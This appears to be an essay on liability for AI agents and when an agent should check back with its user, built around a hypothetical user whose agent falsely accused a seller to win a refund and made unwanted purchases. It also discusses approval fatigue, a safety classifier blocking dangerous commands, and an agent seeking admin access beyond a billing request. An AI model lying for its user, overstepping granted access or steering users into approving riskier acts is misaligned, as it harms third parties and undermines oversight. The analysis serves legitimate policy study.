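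The statute applies to Dana as well as her provider, because she used the system. But it doesn't make either of them liable without a separate legal claim, and they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If the seller sued Dana in California, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the software had acted on its own. She would have to explain what she could or couldn't have foreseen. She could argue that she'd had no reason to expect a lie and that the provider should have prevented it.

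The EU's new strict liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), would do little for the seller. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its preamble counts AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. But the directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an agent that went on sale in Europe earlier that year may still come under the 1985 rules.

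Several of its provisions suit AI agents well:

- A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, so replacing the model overnight wouldn't protect Dana's provider.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The court may also have to presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.
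- The manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.
- A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, so the provider couldn't pay an injured stranger less because Dana had been careless.

However, the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. It doesn't cover a lower marketplace rating or lost sales on their own. If the seller is a company, it can't claim at all, because only human beings can. Dana couldn't use the directive to recover the $600 for her ticket either.

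The victim of an attack post could claim if the post caused a recognised psychological injury, but not against the makers of free, open-source software supplied outside a business. The seller would have to rely on each country's rules on false statements and carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

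In the United States, the federal government has mostly argued that existing law is enough. On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event that AI agents are tools, and that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson was criticising companies for describing agents as if they were people to avoid liability. Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson also said that where companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed the systems carrying out someone's instructions.

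Ferguson is right that calling software an independent actor shouldn't excuse the company that built it. But his argument works best when the tool did what someone told it to do, and nobody told Dana's agent to lie. Hennis reads Ferguson's remarks as placing liability on whoever gave the instruction. In the refund case, that would suggest Dana is liable, although the provider had far more influence over whether the agent would lie. The remarks aren't a legal rule, and the FTC mainly polices businesses, so it is more likely to investigate the provider than Dana. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly over their safety controls for agents.

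The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This approach works only if victims can win their lawsuits. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Paul Ohm, another law professor, told a Senate hearing that the main federal hacking statute is poorly suited to AI agents because it requires someone to access a computer intentionally.

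Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, broke with the White House and much of his own party by calling for new rules, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that it could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This division is sensible because it holds the party that knows more to a stricter standard. But the bill covers only hacking, and Dana's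 agent had permission to enter the account it used.

Two other proposals are closer to what the seller needs. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Private individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Nicholas Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If it covers lost sales, the seller could claim from a developer without showing that anyone had been careless or meant to lie.

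## When the agent must check back with its user

Checking back means stopping to get the user's decision before acting further. One question at the right moment could have changed the outcome in each of Dana's four cases. If her agent had asked her whether the goods had arrived damaged, for example, the seller would have had no reason to complain.

If the agent is part of Dana, though, it would seem to need permission no more than Dana's hand does to pick up a cup. Closer integration should therefore mean a weaker duty to ask.

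But someone who reaches for a cup sees and feels their hand moving, and can pull it back if the cup is hot. Dana received no feedback until her agent had finished. People also pause over their own important decisions, for example by sleeping on a job offer.

Integration also makes mistakes harder to see. An agent that barely knows Dana makes obvious ones, such as calling her colleague by the wrong name. After learning from two years of her messages, it makes fewer mistakes, but those sound like something she would write. She is also less likely to look for them, because one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting a device as part of her mind is that she accepts what it provides without checking.

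### What a legal agent must ask and report

Agency law also describes one person as an extension of another, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that this is a reason for the agent to stay in touch with the principal. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, contrasts a legal agent, who "elongates" the principal, with fiduciaries who act as substitutes and decide what is best for someone. The principal can give new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret them in light of what the principal wants now.

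A legal agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. That authority also covers whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's aims, under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025). Someone hired to drive a package across the country can therefore buy petrol on the principal's account without asking. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand it to mean.

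A duty to ask when in doubt follows from the word "reasonably". If an assistant sees two readings of an instruction and could easily phone the principal, it is usually unreasonable to pick one without asking. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), authority also ends once circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the conference has moved online since Dana gave her instruction months ago, an assistant couldn't rely on her earlier enthusiasm for going.

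Open Casebook also has an example similar to Dana's arbitration clause. Paul authorises Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause sending any claims about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept it, because nobody would expect a book purchase to settle Paul's rights over something unrelated. In a real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. Dana's clause was more closely connected to what her agent was doing, because it covered disputes with the website. Whether her agent had authority to accept it is therefore doubtful, which is a good reason for the agent to ask her.

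Besides the duty of obedience, a legal agent has a duty to report (section 8.11). As DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* explains, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal the facts that matter to the agent's duties, including facts about the agent's own conduct. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a court held that a chief executive may have breached this duty by not telling the board about changes to the pay of a senior executive she was hiring. The duty doesn't require an agent to break a stronger duty to someone else, and the principal can say that she doesn't want certain kinds of information. A California statute similarly requires an agent to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of what the agent does (*Ca. Civ. Code § 2020*).

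A human assistant in the position of Dana's agent would therefore have had to tell her that the ticket was non-refundable. Telling her would not have helped much unless it happened before the purchase or soon enough afterwards for her to act on it. Many airlines let customers cancel even non-refundable tickets within 24 hours, so a message that evening might have saved her the $600.

### A rule for when to ask

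An assistant who asked about everything would be no help, so a duty to ask needs a limit. A simple rule compares what a question is likely to save with what it costs. It uses four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the act departs from what the user wants.
- **L** is the loss if it does.
- **q** is the chance that the user would catch the problem if the agent asked.
- **c** is the cost of interrupting her, including any delay.

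If the agent acts without asking, the average loss is p × L. If it asks, the user catches a share q of the bad acts, which saves q × p × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when

q × p × L > c.

Suppose Dana's agent gets 19 out of 20 purchases right, so p is 5%. She catches 90% of the mistakes it shows her, and each interruption costs her $2 worth of time. The whole price is wasted if the purchase is wrong. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the rule works:

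| Purchase | q | p | L | Average saving from asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 ticket | 90% | 5% | $600 | $27.00 | $2 | Yes |
| $20 purchase | 90% | 5% | $20 | $0.90 | $2 | No |
| $600 ticket, if Dana approves out of habit | 5% | 5% | $600 | $1.50 | $2 | No |

It is worth asking an attentive user about the ticket even if the agent is usually right. Asking saves more than $2 on average as long as more than about 1 in 270 such tickets would be unwanted. For the $20 purchase, more than 1 in 9 would have to be unwanted.

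Even a small purchase can be worth checking with the user if the agent has good reason to doubt that the user would approve. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. They note that seeking the best price is sensible, but a bird flu outbreak makes it hard to tell whether a high price is still acceptable. If Dana would lose $25 on the eggs and there is an even chance that she would refuse them, asking saves $11.25 on average.

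Under the rule, the agent shouldn't ask Dana about a $600 ticket if she approves requests out of habit. This seems perverse because the ticket is just as risky as before, but asking has become nearly useless, since she would say yes to almost anything. The rule only compares asking with going ahead, so it doesn't follow that the agent should buy the ticket. The agent could instead hold the fare without paying, leave the booking to Dana, or ask in a way that makes her think.

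Asking too often can also cause the habit. Suppose 50 questions about small purchases reduce q from 90% to 5%. The next question about a $600 ticket then saves $1.50 instead of $27. That $25.50 loss comes to about 50 cents for each small question, so an agent that counted only the $2 interruption would ask too often.

The rule also shows why closer integration doesn't simply remove the need to ask. Suppose it reduces p from 5% to 1%, but Dana now trusts the agent so much that q falls from 90% to 20%. Asking about the ticket would save only $1.20 on average, less than the $2 it costs to ask, so the agent goes ahead and the average loss is $6 per ticket. With the less integrated agent, she pays $2 for each question and loses an average of $3 to mistakes she misses, or $5 in total. She is slightly better off with the agent that knows her less well, because she still checks what it does.

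The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because the same model that misunderstands Dana also has to judge how likely it is that it has misunderstood her. If it has wrongly concluded that she wants her refund by any available means, it will set p close to zero and won't ask her. Some checks therefore have to depend on features of the act itself rather than on the agent's confidence.

### Questions that no saving can replace

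The rule assumes that the agent may act without asking, which is not always true. If Dana's instruction had capped the price at $400, the agent would have had no actual authority to spend $600, however certain it was that she would agree. Asking her could catch a mistake, and her approval would also give the agent authority to spend the extra $200. Likewise, when only she can give consent, the agent has no authority until she gives it, as with the dentist who had to ask before pulling a tooth.

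If Dana doesn't reply, what the agent may do depends on why it asked. If it already has authority and asked only as a precaution, it might reasonably wait an hour and then buy the ticket before the fare rises. If it needs her permission, it still doesn't have it. A careless yes does little to prevent mistakes, but it may well authorise the purchase, and the airline could hold her to it.

When an agent has a conflict of interest, its user's consent may not be enough. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only after the agent has disclosed the important facts. She must also consent to a specific act or to a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. DeMott contrasts this with the general consent that sets up an agency relationship, which can bind a principal to later deals that she no longer wants. If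 courts applied section 8.06 to software, Dana's instruction to take care of routine matters might cover booking an ordinary flight, but it wouldn't allow the agent to choose a more expensive one because the agent's provider earned a commission.

Asking the user doesn't make every act acceptable either. If the agent had asked a dishonest user whether to invent some damage, the user might have said yes. The act would then have matched the user's wishes, so p would be zero, but the seller would be just as badly off. Section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions, so a legal agent would have to refuse.

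### Five roles for the user

Providers can decide how often an agent asks without changing how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and distinguishes five roles that the user can have. Dana's trip could go differently under each of them:

| User's role | How the booking might go |
|---|---|
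| Operator | Dana plans the trip and looks for flights, and the agent helps when she wants it |
| Collaborator | Dana and the agent divide up the work, and she can take over its part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans the trip but asks about her preferences, such as how early she is willing to leave |
| Approver | The agent picks a flight and asks her to confirm it before paying |
| Observer | The agent books the flight, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

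Dana was an observer in all four cases, and an inattentive one, because she didn't know there was anything to observe. The essay recommends the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions. It leaves open how to stop approvers from agreeing to everything without thinking, and how an agent can reliably tell which acts are consequential enough to need approval. It also warns that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier acts.

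The consultant role may be better for the ticket. Dana can approve a flight with one click, but she has to think to answer "Do you want to go to this conference, and how much would you spend?" Desai and Riedl suggest that AI agents explain themselves before they act, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them afterwards. An explanation would help Dana most if it included the price and refund conditions, because she has almost nothing to judge if the agent only asks "Shall I go ahead?"

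### How often people really check

The best data on habitual approval comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, used to ask users by default before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them.

If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Users may also reject plans more often because plans give them more to disagree with.

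Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the command in one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, the figure used in the example of habitual approval.

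The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so Dana might be more careful with her own $600. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. Still, a person who misses a clearly dangerous command could easily fail to notice that a flight is on the wrong day.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Its earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, looked at how habits change with experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, that share is over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, but the rate at which people interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%.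 Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. That can work well for programmers who have the agent open on their screens, but not for someone who isn't watching, as Dana wasn't.

Anthropic addresses habitual approval by having another program do most of the checking. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Under the rule for asking, this check is well worth making because its q is high and its c is very low.

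A classifier may also detect when an act goes beyond an instruction. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for permission to view billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch. A similar program could compare a $600 fare with a $400 limit. But it couldn't determine whether Dana wanted to go to the conference, or whether her goods were damaged, unless its input included that information. It also couldn't give the agent authority that Dana hadn't given.

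### Longer tasks with less supervision

Agents are making more unsupervised decisions because they can do longer tasks. METR estimated, according to The Decoder, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. These figures measure how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs, and they come largely from software work.

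An agent has more opportunities to depart from its instructions on a longer task. Suppose each hour of work has a 1% chance, independent of the other hours, of including something the user wouldn't want. A five-hour task then has about a 5% chance of including at least one such thing, and a 27-hour task about a 24% chance. A user who gives approval at the start approves all those later choices without seeing them.

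Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because people don't have to watch it, but the less they watch, the more they depend on the software around the model to stop it at the right moment and repair its mistakes. To see how well developers and researchers describe these safeguards, they examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, such as technical guides:

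| What the document described | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent could use | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential act | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an act | 1 |

The table suggests that people outside a company usually can't find out when its agent will stop and ask. It doesn't show that actual products lack the safeguards, because the documents aren't a representative sample, one person did most of the coding, and many of the papers were about other things. Another 40 documents mentioned checks of some kind without saying clearly when they happened. Not knowing when an agent will ask is a problem for Dana too, because she has to decide how much to trust hers before she has seen it make a mistake.

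Shi and DiFranzo recommend that the agent check with its user mainly before acts that are hard to reverse, when it is uncertain, and when an act affects other people. They don't recommend asking about everything, because constant requests tire users and lead to superficial consent. A log may later prove to Dana that the agent bought a ticket, but she needs a check beforehand to stop the purchase.

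### Signed mandates and people outside the arrangement

Payment systems are starting to record what a user has allowed. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the user is present, she signs a digital mandate for the exact items and price. If she will be away, she can sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase, such as a maximum price. The signature is cryptographic, so a shop or bank can check that nobody has altered the mandate.

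A mandate for one conference ticket at no more than $400 would have helped both Dana and the airline. The airline could have seen the limit before selling her a $600 ticket, which it couldn't learn from her login and card. Shi and DiFranzo describe related work on delegation in which authority is limited, auditable and revocable, and a user's general aim isn't assumed to permit every later step. But a vague instruction is still vague after it is signed. If Dana signed a mandate for "routine purchases", everyone could prove what she had signed and still disagree about what it covered. And if she signed out of habit, she would be taking no more care than when she clicks a button.

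Mandates do little for people who aren't part of the payment. Dana's colleague needs to know whether she has agreed to the deadline, and the seller needs a way to correct a false complaint. Riedl and Desai observe that computer science has mostly studied the relationship between an agent and its user or programmer, and has neglected the third parties that agency law considers. Similarly, Shi and DiFranzo found clear effects on third parties in 30 of their 63 documents, but those documents seldom explained how the people affected would find out or object.

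Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a person affected by an agent's act should receive an identifier for it, the reason the agent was entitled to act, the responsible organisation's name, and a way to get mistakes corrected. With these, the seller could have disputed the complaint without access to Dana's account or instructions. This would help considerably, but only after the harm. The rule for asking would protect the seller earlier if L included the seller's losses, because when L counts only Dana's losses, a successful lie that brings her $80 looks like a benefit.

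### What should trigger a question

Because the agent's own estimate of p can be wrong, a provider might make certain features of an act trigger a question automatically. Six plausible triggers would have different effects in Dana's cases:

| Trigger | Email | Ticket | Terms of use | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Partly: she can ask for more time | Yes | Yes, if she can't withdraw from the clause | Partly: she can withdraw it, but some damage may remain |
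| Expensive | No | Yes | No immediate cost | No: it brings in money |
| New for this user | Probably not | Yes, if she rarely travels | Probably not | Probably |
| Affects other people | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Creates a legal commitment | Usually not | Yes | Yes | No, but it may create liability |
| Speaks in the user's name | Yes | Only to place an order | Yes, by saying that she agrees | Yes |

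A spending limit is the easiest trigger to build, and it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. But it would have caught only the ticket, not the accusation, which did the most harm to someone else. Providers that rely mainly on payment approvals miss much of what a personal agent can do wrong.

Speaking in the user's name has the opposite problem: as a trigger, it is too broad. It covers the email and the accusation, but also every "Thanks, got it" that Dana's agent sends. If she had to approve all of those, she would soon approve everything without checking it. A narrower trigger would apply to promises and to factual claims that only she can confirm. The accusation contained such a claim. Dana had the goods in front of her, so she would almost certainly have caught the mistake, and answering would have taken her a few seconds.

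Legal commitment is also too broad a reason to check back if it means asking about every website's terms. Dana could settle most of these cases in advance by telling her agent to accept ordinary terms but ask about arbitration clauses. That instruction would give the agent real authority for many later clicks. The agent wouldn't have to guess how she felt about arbitration clauses, though it would still have to recognise them.

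Irreversibility is probably the best general trigger for checking back about acts that mainly affect the user, because people can tolerate many mistakes they can undo. When an act is irreversible, the agent can also choose a safer one instead of asking. It could hold a fare for a day, or tell the colleague that Dana will confirm the deadline tomorrow. Effects on other people need a separate trigger, because an act that Dana can undo for herself may still leave the seller with a low rating.

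Novelty is the least reliable trigger if the agent has to judge it alone, but providers can detect some of it because they know when they have replaced the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew them when the model, tools or surroundings change. A provider could apply the same idea to Dana's agent by having it check with Dana more often for a few weeks after an update, until the new model has a track record.
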